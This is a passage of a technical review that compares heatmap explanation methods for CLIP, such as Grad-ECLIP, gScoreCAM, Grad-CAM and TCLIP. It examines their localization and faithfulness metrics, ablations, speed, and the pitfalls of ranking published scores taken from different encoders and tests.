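Grad-ECLIP has a large lead in the pointing game, but CLIPSurgery has the highest mask IoU. To see how this can happen, suppose an image has ten patches and the object covers four of them. The first map gives the object's patches values of 1, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, and every background patch 0. The second gives all four object patches 0.9, one background patch 1, and the other five background patches 0.3.

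The first map scores a hit in the pointing game, and all of its energy is inside the object. But if patches above 0.5 count as bright, its bright area contains only one of the object's four patches, so its mask IoU is 0.25. The second map misses in the pointing game, and only 59 percent of its energy is inside the object. But its bright area contains the whole object and one extra patch, so its mask IoU is 0.8.

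Average precision suggests that Grad-ECLIP's maps are more like the first one. They order the pixels better than CLIPSurgery's do, so their mask IoU is probably lower because the dimmer parts of the object fall below the threshold. A lower threshold might recover some of those parts. Unadjusted, CLIPSurgery's maps are the better starting point for cutting an object out of a photograph. But the deletion test shows that uniform brightness over the whole object is a disadvantage for finding the patches that matter most to CLIP.

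Grad-CAM's score of 0.185 is remarkably bad. Always pointing at the center would probably score well above that, because the main object in an ImageNet photograph is usually near the middle. Grad-CAM did far better in the pointing game that Yang and colleagues ran on PASCAL VOC, scoring 82.9 percent with CLIP's RN50. The datasets differ, but such a large gap suggests that the problem is applying Grad-CAM to the penultimate block of a vision transformer, rather than Grad-CAM itself.

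### The spatial weight, the layers and the heads

Setting the spatial weight $\lambda_i$ to 1 everywhere lowers Grad-ECLIP's IMD on ImageNet from 0.14 to 0.12 and its pointing-game score from 0.890 to 0.836. The energy score falls the most, from 0.600 to 0.441, slightly below HilaCAM's. But the mask IoU rises from 0.287 to 0.331. According to Zhao and colleagues, the spatial weight removes noise around the object but also dims parts of the object.

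Even without the spatial weight, Grad-ECLIP keeps about nine tenths of its improvement over Grad-CAM, both in IMD on ImageNet and in the pointing game, so most of the improvement on ImageNet comes from the value vectors and the channel weights. The spatial weight matters more on COCO, where removing it lowers the IMD from 0.033 to 0.001 for image retrieval and from 0.051 to −0.009 for text retrieval.

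The team gives no scores for maps that use the softmax attention as the spatial weight. These maps look similar to raw attention, which is last or tied for last in every column for IMD and localization. If they are as similar as they look, they would do about as badly, and much worse than maps with no spatial weight.

MaskCLIP gives an idea of what the gradient adds, since it uses the same value vectors without one. Let $t$ and $u$ be the text and image embeddings scaled to length 1, $S$ the CLIP score, and $P$ the remaining steps of the network, treated as linear. For a patch with value vector $v_i$, the two methods compute

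$$\text{MaskCLIP: } \cos(t, P v_i), \qquad \text{Grad-ECLIP with } \lambda_i = 1\text{: } \frac{(t - S\,u) \cdot P v_i}{\lVert F_I \rVert}$$

The gradient subtracts part of what the patch has in common with the whole image. It also makes longer value vectors count for more, whereas the cosine ignores their length. These two differences seem to matter a great deal, since MaskCLIP scores 0.05 in IMD and 0.404 in the pointing game, while Grad-ECLIP without the spatial weight scores 0.12 and 0.836. We can't tell from this comparison which difference matters more.

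Adding maps from earlier layers of the image encoder made the results worse. The table gives the IMD on COCO.

| Layers, counted from the last | Image retrieval | Text retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.033 | 0.051 |
| 2 | 0.027 | 0.035 |
| 4 | −0.044 | −0.065 |
| 8 | −0.183 | −0.244 |
| 10 | −0.141 | −0.187 |
| 12 | −0.147 | −0.187 |

(The paper reports 0.025 for text retrieval with two layers, but its insertion and deletion scores differ by 0.035.) With eight layers, the IMD is far below that of raw attention, which has −0.046 and −0.038. Inserting the half of the image ranked most important found the right image less than 5 percent of the time on average, while deleting those pixels still found it 23 percent of the time. The eight-layer maps probably highlight the background more than the objects. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the earlier layers add noise, but noise alone would not pick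 out the unimportant pixels so reliably.

Zhao's team compared one attention head with twelve only by eye, so the effect of this choice on the scores is unknown. Cui and Fan object that Grad-ECLIP explains an altered model, and the deletion and insertion tests are relevant to this objection. With a single head in the last layer, CLIP classified only about 2 percent of their images correctly, so it could hardly reach an average accuracy of 38 percent in the insertion test. Zhao's team must have used the single head only to make the maps and the ordinary CLIP to classify the images. The maps therefore predict the original model's behavior better than the baselines do, even though they come from an altered one. Maps made with all twelve heads might predict it even better.

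### Speed

Grad-ECLIP takes 0.0165 seconds per image on an Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics card. Grad-CAM takes 0.0114 seconds, HilaCAM 0.0228, M2IB 0.58, CLIPSurgery 2.94 and RISE 6.24. At these speeds, 10,000 images would take less than three minutes with Grad-ECLIP and about eight hours with CLIPSurgery. Grad-ECLIP is fast because its backward pass stops at the last attention layer and it doesn't score masked images.

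### Attributes and phrases

Zhao and colleagues also used the maps to study what CLIP can distinguish. They took 50 images from CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes with simple geometric objects, and made maps for prompts such as "red object" or "left object". They measured the cosine similarity between each map and the outlines of the matching objects. The similarity averaged 0.67 for colors, 0.60 for shapes, 0.58 for materials, 0.46 for sizes and 0.28 for positions. Adding "left" to "sphere" did not change how well the map matched the sphere on the left.

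The Grad-ECLIP paper concludes that CLIP handles colors well and relative positions badly. The maps alone can't establish this, because a map might not show all the information CLIP uses. Comparing CLIP's scores for "left sphere" on a scene and on its mirror image would be a more direct test.

The team found that the map for an adjective-noun or verb-noun phrase looks much like the sum of the maps for its two words. When the phrase matched the image, the cosine similarity between the phrase's map and the sum was 0.98 for both types. They infer that CLIP processes the words separately and adds up the results. The product of the two maps was much less similar to the phrase's map, at 0.79 and 0.72. But taking the higher of the two values at each position gave 0.96 and 0.97, almost as high as adding, so the evidence for addition specifically is weak.

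For the text "white horse" and a picture with horses but no white one, the map highlights the horses that are there and looks almost the same as the map for "horse". A bright region therefore doesn't mean that the image contains what the whole phrase describes.

### The user study

Zhao and colleagues ran a user trust study with 34 participants to test whether the heatmaps help people judge CLIP. The average result rose from 67.6 percent without the heatmaps to 80.0 percent with them.

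Every participant saw the heatmaps in the second round, so some of the rise could come from practice or a second look at the task. Showing the heatmaps first to half of the participants would have separated these effects from that of the heatmaps. The reported p-value also appears to come from a one-sided test, which considers only whether the heatmaps help and so gives half the usual two-sided value. The study provides some evidence that the heatmaps are useful to people, but 12 points probably overstates their effect.

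### Tests by other researchers

*Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) used Grad-ECLIP as a baseline for its method, FIxLIP. FIxLIP runs CLIP on many masked images and captions and estimates how much each word, each patch and each pair of them contributes to the score. On 1,000 COCO examples with ViT-B/32, FIxLIP did better than Grad-ECLIP at finding which words and patches to delete or insert. This version of the test records the CLIP score instead of accuracy and continues until nothing is left, so a random order scores zero.

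Grad-ECLIP's result is weaker partly because deleting some patches raises the score. The ReLU sets negative contributions to zero, so Grad-ECLIP can't distinguish these patches from irrelevant ones. Baniecki and colleagues also masked words and patches at random and tested how well each method's values predicted the order of the resulting CLIP scores. The rank correlation was only about 0.5 for the earlier methods they compared.

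The results of their other test look worse for Grad-ECLIP than they are. They combined four ImageNet photographs into one image, wrote prompts that named one to four of the objects, and measured how much of each explanation linked a word to the right photograph. A random explanation scores 0.25.

| Method | 1 object | 2 objects | 3 objects | 4 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
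| HilaCAM | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| FIxLIP, one version | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.83 |

Grad-ECLIP seems to do little better than chance with four objects. But it produces one heatmap for the whole prompt, and the test uses that heatmap for every word. If the prompt names $K$ objects and the map has no negative values, then only the brightness in an object's own photograph counts as correct for that object's word:

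$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K} (\text{brightness in photograph } k)}{K \times (\text{total brightness})} \le \frac{1}{K}$$

Even a perfect heatmap could therefore score no more than 0.5 with two objects, 0.33 with three and 0.25 with four. Grad-ECLIP scores close to this limit with two or more objects. Its 0.28 with four objects is slightly above the limit, so the maps in the test probably included some negative values. The decline reflects the limits of a single heatmap, and a user can avoid this by making a separate map for each object's name. The score for one object is the better test of localization, and on that test Grad-ECLIP is ahead of HilaCAM but clearly behind FIxLIP.

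Baniecki and colleagues also warn that heavily masked images look so unlike CLIP's training data that CLIP's scores for them may mean little. The warning also applies to the insertion test by Zhao's team, since the test's first 20 steps reveal at most a tenth of the image.

*Quantifying Explanation Sensitivity in CLIP* (Calixto, 2025), an undergraduate thesis at the Federal University of Pernambuco, tested how much heatmaps change when the image changes slightly. Calixto altered the pixels of 5,285 photographs by between 4 and 32 of the 255 brightness levels, in the direction that raised the CLIP score, and compared nine methods' heatmaps before and after.

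Grad-ECLIP's maps preserved the order of their pixels best, with a rank correlation of 0.655 for the smallest change and 0.615 for the largest. CLIPSurgery was next, with 0.636 and 0.588. On structural similarity, which compares local patterns of brightness, Grad-ECLIP scored 0.56 to 0.52, below most of the other methods. The thesis still concludes that Grad-ECLIP and CLIPSurgery were the most stable on all the measures. Raw attention had the highest structural similarity, at 0.88 to 0.87, but Calixto points out that a map can be stable because it hardly responds to the image's content.

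Only 15 to 19 percent of Grad-ECLIP's 100 brightest pixels stayed among the brightest 100. Because 100 pixels cover less than half of one patch, even a slight shift of the peak can replace them all.

Other results also raise doubts about the experiment. RISE's overlap was 0.002, which is what two unrelated maps of 224 by 224 pixels would have by chance. Its two maps may have differed because RISE drew new random masks or used too few, not because the image was altered. Grad-ECLIP's rank correlation was also well below 1 after the smallest change, but fell by only 0.04 more when the change became eight times as large. CLIP may be very sensitive to tiny changes of this kind, or the code may have processed the original and altered images differently. Running the same comparison on two identical copies of each image would show which, because any method without randomness should then score exactly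 1.

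## Comparing the methods and their design choices across studies

All four methods fit one formula:

$$H_i = \text{ReLU}\!\left(\lambda_i \sum_k w_k A_{ik}\right)$$

Here $A_{ik}$ is the value of channel $k$ at position $i$, $w_k$ is the channel weight, and $\lambda_i$ is the spatial weight. The methods differ in what they use for each of these terms. Researchers have tested some of these choices one at a time, but the main papers on gScoreCAM and Grad-ECLIP use different encoders and different measures, so their scores can't be ranked together.

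### The design choices side by side

The numbers of passes for ScoreCAM and gScoreCAM are for RN50x16.

| | Grad-CAM | ScoreCAM | gScoreCAM | Grad-ECLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target score | Cosine, logit or softmax probability | Score of each masked image, probably the logit | Same as ScoreCAM | Cosine |
| Tensor used as the map | Last feature maps on a ResNet; varies on a transformer | Last feature maps | Last feature maps on a ResNet; penultimate block on a transformer | Value vectors of the last attention layer |
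| Channel weight | Gradient averaged over positions | Softmax over the masked images' scores | Same, but only for the 300 channels with the highest average gradients | Gradient at the attention layer's output |
| Spatial weight | None | None | None | Query-key similarity, rescaled to between 0 and 1 |
| Negative channel weights | Possible | Impossible | Impossible | Possible |
| Negative map values | Set to zero | Don't occur on a ResNet | Don't occur on a ResNet | Set to zero |
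| Passes per image | 1 forward, 1 backward | 3,073 forward | 301 forward, 1 backward | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Encoder it suits | ResNets; on transformers, it depends on the tensor | ResNets | ResNets | Vision transformers; also runs on ResNets |

Grad-ECLIP is the only one of the four methods that alters CLIP, by running the last attention layer with a single head. Cui and Fan acknowledge that other explanation methods, including the original CAM, also use a stand-in for the original model. But those methods retrain the stand-in until it performs much like the original, whereas Grad-ECLIP uses CLIP's weights without retraining. ScoreCAM and gScoreCAM don't change CLIP, but they run it on masked images, which look unlike most of CLIP's training data.

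### Which choices have controlled tests

A controlled test changes one design choice and keeps the rest of the method, the encoder and the data the same. The table covers tests on CLIP.

| Design choice | Controlled test? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which channels to keep, and how many | Yes, on RN50x16 | Choosing by gradient is better than choosing at random, but only modestly |
| Spatial weight on or off | Yes, on ViT-B/16 | Turning it on improves pointing and faithfulness but covers less of the object |
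| Number of layers | Yes, on ViT-B/16 | For images, the last layer alone is best |
| Softmax probability or logit as the target | Yes, for Grad-CAM on ViT-B/16 | The softmax improves segmentation |
| Masked scores or gradients as channel weights | Partly, on RN50x16 | Masked scores do much better, but they also make every weight positive |
| Tensor used as the map | Not in the original papers | Unknown |
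| One attention head or twelve | Only by eye | Maps with one head look tidier |
| Setting negative values to zero | No | Unknown |

The most important gap is that the comparisons don't isolate the effect of the tensor. When Zhao and colleagues compare Grad-CAM with a version of Grad-ECLIP without the spatial weight, the tensor, the point where they take the gradient and the number of heads all change at once. This version already achieves most of Grad-ECLIP's improvement over Grad-CAM on ImageNet, so it's unclear which change is responsible. Grad-CAM applied slightly later in the network, after the last block's first layer normalization, should produce nearly the same map as this version of Grad-ECLIP.

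The code library a team used doesn't determine which tensor they chose. According to Wall and colleagues, PyTorchCAM's version for vision transformers uses the tokens after the first layer normalization, but Chen and colleagues, who built on that library, chose the penultimate block.

The methods share a formula, so one could swap their parts. Adding Grad-ECLIP's spatial weight to a Grad-CAM map would show whether the spatial weight helps only with value vectors. Using gScoreCAM's masked scores to weight the value vectors would separate the effect of the weights from the effect of the tensor being weighted, although value vectors can be negative and might make poor masks.

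### Why the published scores can't be ranked together

Chen's team ran gScoreCAM on RN50x16, RN50x4 and ViT-B/32. Zhao's team used none of these encoders. They measured Grad-ECLIP on ViT-B/16 and showed a few maps for RN50.

The two studies also measure different things on COCO. Chen's team draws boxes for class names, while Zhao's team deletes pixels and checks whether CLIP can still match images with full captions. Even measures with similar names can give different results. gScoreCAM's best-known result is a BoxAcc of about 21 percent, and Grad-ECLIP has a mask IoU of about 0.29. BoxAcc is the percentage of boxes that reach an IoU of 0.5, whereas mask IoU is an average. For example, a method whose boxes all had an IoU of 0.4 would have an average IoU of 0.4 but a BoxAcc of zero.

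*Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* warns against a similar comparison, between BoxAcc for CLIP and top-1 localization accuracy on CUB, a dataset of birds. Top-1 localization requires the network to both find the object and name its class, but in Chen's test CLIP is given the class name. The review's taxonomy lists gScoreCAM but not Grad-ECLIP, which first appeared at ICML, a machine learning conference that the review's search did not cover.

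Deletion scores for the same method also vary with the procedure. Cui and Fan remove 10 percent of the pixels at a time, compared with 0.5 percent in Zhao's test, and replace them with random values. Their accuracies for Grad-ECLIP therefore can't be compared with those in Zhao's table.

The reported times are even less comparable, because the same methods ran much faster in Zhao's test than in Chen's. Grad-CAM was 18 times as fast and HilaCAM was 11 times as fast, even though Zhao's team ran HilaCAM on an encoder with four times as many patches. Chen's team reports 7.40 seconds per heatmap for gScoreCAM on an Nvidia 1080 Ti, and Zhao's team reports 0.0165 seconds for Grad-ECLIP on an RTX 3090. Grad-ECLIP's time is about 450 times as fast, but part of that gap probably comes from differences between the tests.

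One can try to correct for this by dividing each method's time by the time the same paper reports for a method that appears in both papers. Dividing by Grad-CAM's time makes Grad-ECLIP about 24 times as fast as gScoreCAM. Dividing by HilaCAM's time, and using gScoreCAM's time of 0.84 seconds on ViT-B/32, makes it only about 4.5 times as fast. Grad-ECLIP is surely faster, since it needs far fewer passes, but the published times don't show by how much.

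Shared baselines don't make accuracy easy to compare across the papers either. Both papers include Grad-CAM, but one applies it to a ResNet's last feature maps and the other to a transformer's penultimate block. HilaCAM is a better basis for comparison. gScoreCAM was about level with it on ViT-B/32, and Grad-ECLIP was well ahead of it on ViT-B/16, which suggests that Grad-ECLIP would beat gScoreCAM on a transformer. But HilaCAM's rank depends on the test: in Zhao's results, it is ahead of CLIPSurgery on the share of brightness inside the object and far behind it on mask IoU.

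Rankings can also change with the encoder. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) compared thirteen methods on eight image networks, including ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, with the same data, resolution and computing budget for each. The localization rankings changed between networks, and no method was best on every measure. Grad-CAM, which needs little computation, remained a strong choice for localization on most of the transformers. The study covers standard vision networks rather than CLIP, but its results are another reason to doubt that Grad-CAM's poor scores on CLIP's transformers generalize to other transformers.

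### The nearest thing to a head-to-head test

No published study seems to have run gScoreCAM and Grad-ECLIP on the same encoder. Zhao and colleagues left methods that alter the input out of their faithfulness and localization tests, partly because of the computation required, which may be why those tests don't include gScoreCAM. The amount of computation would have been manageable. At the speed Chen's team reported for ViT-B/32, gScoreCAM could process all 12,419 ImageNet-S photographs in about three hours on a single 1080 Ti. ViT-B/16 would take longer, but Zhao's team had a faster card.

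The closest comparison comes from medical imaging. *MedCLIP-SAMv2* (Koleilat, Asgariandehkordi and colleagues, 2024) tested gScoreCAM, Grad-CAM and M2IB on BiomedCLIP, a model similar to CLIP that was trained on biomedical images and text and uses a vision transformer as its image encoder. The Grad-ECLIP paper also includes M2IB among its baselines.

The team used the heatmaps to outline breast tumors in ultrasound images, brain tumors in MRI scans, and lungs in X-rays and CT scans. Their system splits each heatmap into bright and dark pixels and removes small bright regions. It then passes boxes or points to the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a separate network that draws a precise outline. They scored the outlines with the Dice coefficient. For a predicted region $B$ and a true region $O$, it is

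$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\,|B \cap O|}{|B| + |O|}$$

The table gives the average over the four tasks, in percent, before and after the team trained BiomedCLIP further on radiology images.

| Heatmap method | Original BiomedCLIP | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| M2IB | 74.23 | 78.21 |
| gScoreCAM | 59.86 | 61.73 |
| Grad-CAM | 28.78 | 30.60 |

gScoreCAM scores about twice as high as Grad-CAM, so its advantage isn't confined to ResNets. These figures measure the whole system, however. M2IB's own score was 58.80 just before SAM and 78.21 after it. SAM can turn a rough box in the right place into a nearly perfect outline, but it can't do much with a box in the wrong place, so it may have widened the gaps between the methods.

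M2IB probably had an advantage too, because Koleilat and colleagues chose the text prompts using its maps. They compared six kinds of prompts on the test images and used the best one for each task in their main results. For brain tumors, the Dice score ranged from 38.68 to 77.12 percent depending on the prompt, a far larger difference than the one between M2IB and gScoreCAM.

The two studies together don't establish whether Grad-ECLIP would beat gScoreCAM, even though Grad-ECLIP beat M2IB in one and M2IB beat gScoreCAM in the other. M2IB is more than 45 points ahead of Grad-CAM on the medical images, but on ImageNet-S it is only slightly ahead in mask IoU and slightly behind in average precision. Since the gap between two methods can change that much between studies, the order of gScoreCAM and Grad-ECLIP could change too.

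### Borrowed baselines in the TCLIP paper

A workshop paper on a newer method, TCLIP, illustrates what can go wrong when researchers combine published scores. Khan and Lee (2026), in *What does CLIP see per token?*, wanted a separate heatmap for each word of a prompt. TCLIP takes the final vectors of the patches and the words, projects them into CLIP's shared space, and computes the cosine for every pair. If $p_j$ is the projected vector of patch $j$ and $t_i$ that of word $i$, the map for the word is

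$$S_{ij} = \cos(t_i, p_j)$$

TCLIP repeats this for 25 shifted copies of the image, lines the maps up again, and averages them after discarding extreme values.

TCLIP's maps may locate objects well, but they can't show what led to the CLIP score. CLIP computes that score from [CLS] and the end-of-text marker, and TCLIP discards both. The final patch vectors it uses instead don't affect the score. Khan and Lee describe TCLIP's result as a decomposition of the score, but their paper includes no deletion or insertion test.

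Khan and Lee compare TCLIP with nine earlier results in a box test on COCO. All nine match those in Chen's paper to two decimal places. Khan and Lee evidently copied them, which is reasonable if the conditions match. The table names the encoder for each result. On the same encoder, ViT-B/32, TCLIP scored 19.07 percent, HilaCAM 12.82 and gScoreCAM 12.73. Some of TCLIP's lead could come from averaging over shifted images, which might also help the other methods, but Khan and Lee don't report a score without the shifts.

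For the ResNets, the table includes ScoreCAM's 20.43 percent but omits gScoreCAM's 20.83, the highest score in Chen's table. The large gap that remains between the two methods is due to comparing a transformer with a ResNet, but a reader could easily conclude that gScoreCAM is much worse than ScoreCAM.

The results on ImageNet-S are more misleading. TCLIP ran on ViT-B/32, but the baseline scores match those that Zhao and colleagues measured on ViT-B/16. The pointing table truncates these scores instead of rounding them, so 0.5759 becomes 0.575. Neither of the paper's ImageNet-S tables names an encoder, so readers can't tell that the rows come from different ones.

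Khan and Lee call TCLIP's pointing-game score of 0.775 a new state of the art, but Zhao's team had already reported 0.8899 for Grad-ECLIP, in the same table as the baseline scores. Grad-ECLIP also had a larger share of brightness inside the object, at 0.600 against TCLIP's 0.445. Khan and Lee leave Grad-ECLIP out of their pointing-game table without explanation, but include it in their segmentation table, where TCLIP has the higher average precision and mask IoU.

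Grad-ECLIP's score of 0.8899 is higher than TCLIP's 0.775, which contradicts the claim that TCLIP has the best published score. But the encoders differ, so the gap doesn't prove that Grad-ECLIP is better at pointing.

The paper also calls TCLIP orders of magnitude more efficient than earlier methods. TCLIP uses 25 forward passes, about 120 times fewer than ScoreCAM and 12 times fewer than gScoreCAM. But Grad-CAM, HilaCAM and Grad-ECLIP need only one forward and one backward pass.

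### What the pointing game misses

*Q-GroundCAM* (Rajabi and Košecká, 2024) describes two weaknesses of the pointing game. A heatmap can have several equally bright peaks, some inside the object's box and some outside, so the result depends on which peak the test uses. Two maps can also both score a hit even if one is dark outside the box and the other is bright all over the image.

They propose several additional measures. One compares the total brightness inside the box, $B_{\text{in}}$, with the total outside, $B_{\text{out}}$. Its formula takes the logarithm of the ratio and then applies a sigmoid, $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, which simplifies to

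$$\sigma\!\left(\log \frac{B_{\text{in}}}{B_{\text{out}}}\right) = \frac{B_{\text{in}}}{B_{\text{in}} + B_{\text{out}}}$$

This share of brightness is what Zhao and colleagues call the energy version of the pointing game, except that it uses a box instead of the object's outline. Grad-ECLIP scores highest in Zhao's table on both the ordinary pointing game and the energy version, so its lead doesn't come only from lucky peaks on otherwise noisy maps.

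Another measure penalizes brightness more heavily the farther it is from the box. If $r$ is the average distance from the box in pixels, weighted by brightness and counting positions inside the box as zero, the penalty is essentially $r/(1+r)$. An average distance of 19 pixels gives 0.95, and 49 pixels gives 0.98. Large differences between bad maps therefore change the penalty only slightly, and most of the reported penalties are above 0.9. Rajabi and Košecká recommend applying a brightness threshold first, which spreads out the scores.

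They compared CLIP, using gScoreCAM, with two versions of BLIP and a version of ALBEF. The table gives their results for 14,481 phrases from Flickr30K Entities, which links caption phrases to boxes. The IoU is calculated using pixels above half brightness, and the last column counts cases where equally bright peaks lie both inside and outside the box.

| Model | Pointing game, percent | IoU | Share of brightness inside the box | Tied peaks |
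|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP, base | 60.08 | 0.09 | 0.43 | 317 |
| BLIP, large | 71.43 | 0.11 | 0.44 | 965 |
| CLIP with gScoreCAM | 75.41 | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0 |
| ALBEF | 87.69 | 0.16 | 0.62 | 10 |

The models are several years old and their scores are mainly of historical interest, but they show how much the pointing game can miss. The large BLIP scores 11 points higher than the base version in the pointing game, but the share of its map's brightness inside the box is hardly any higher. CLIP with gScoreCAM has twice the large BLIP's IoU, with the same share of brightness inside the box.

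On all the study's six test sets, CLIP with gScoreCAM had the highest IoU, while ALBEF had the highest pointing score and the largest share of brightness inside the box. ALBEF had an advantage because its training used boxes to keep its heatmaps inside the object. Rajabi and Košecká conclude that CLIP produces more stray brightness. But they used gScoreCAM only for CLIP, so the stray brightness could come from the heatmap method rather than the model. Also running ordinary Grad-CAM on CLIP would have helped show which was responsible.
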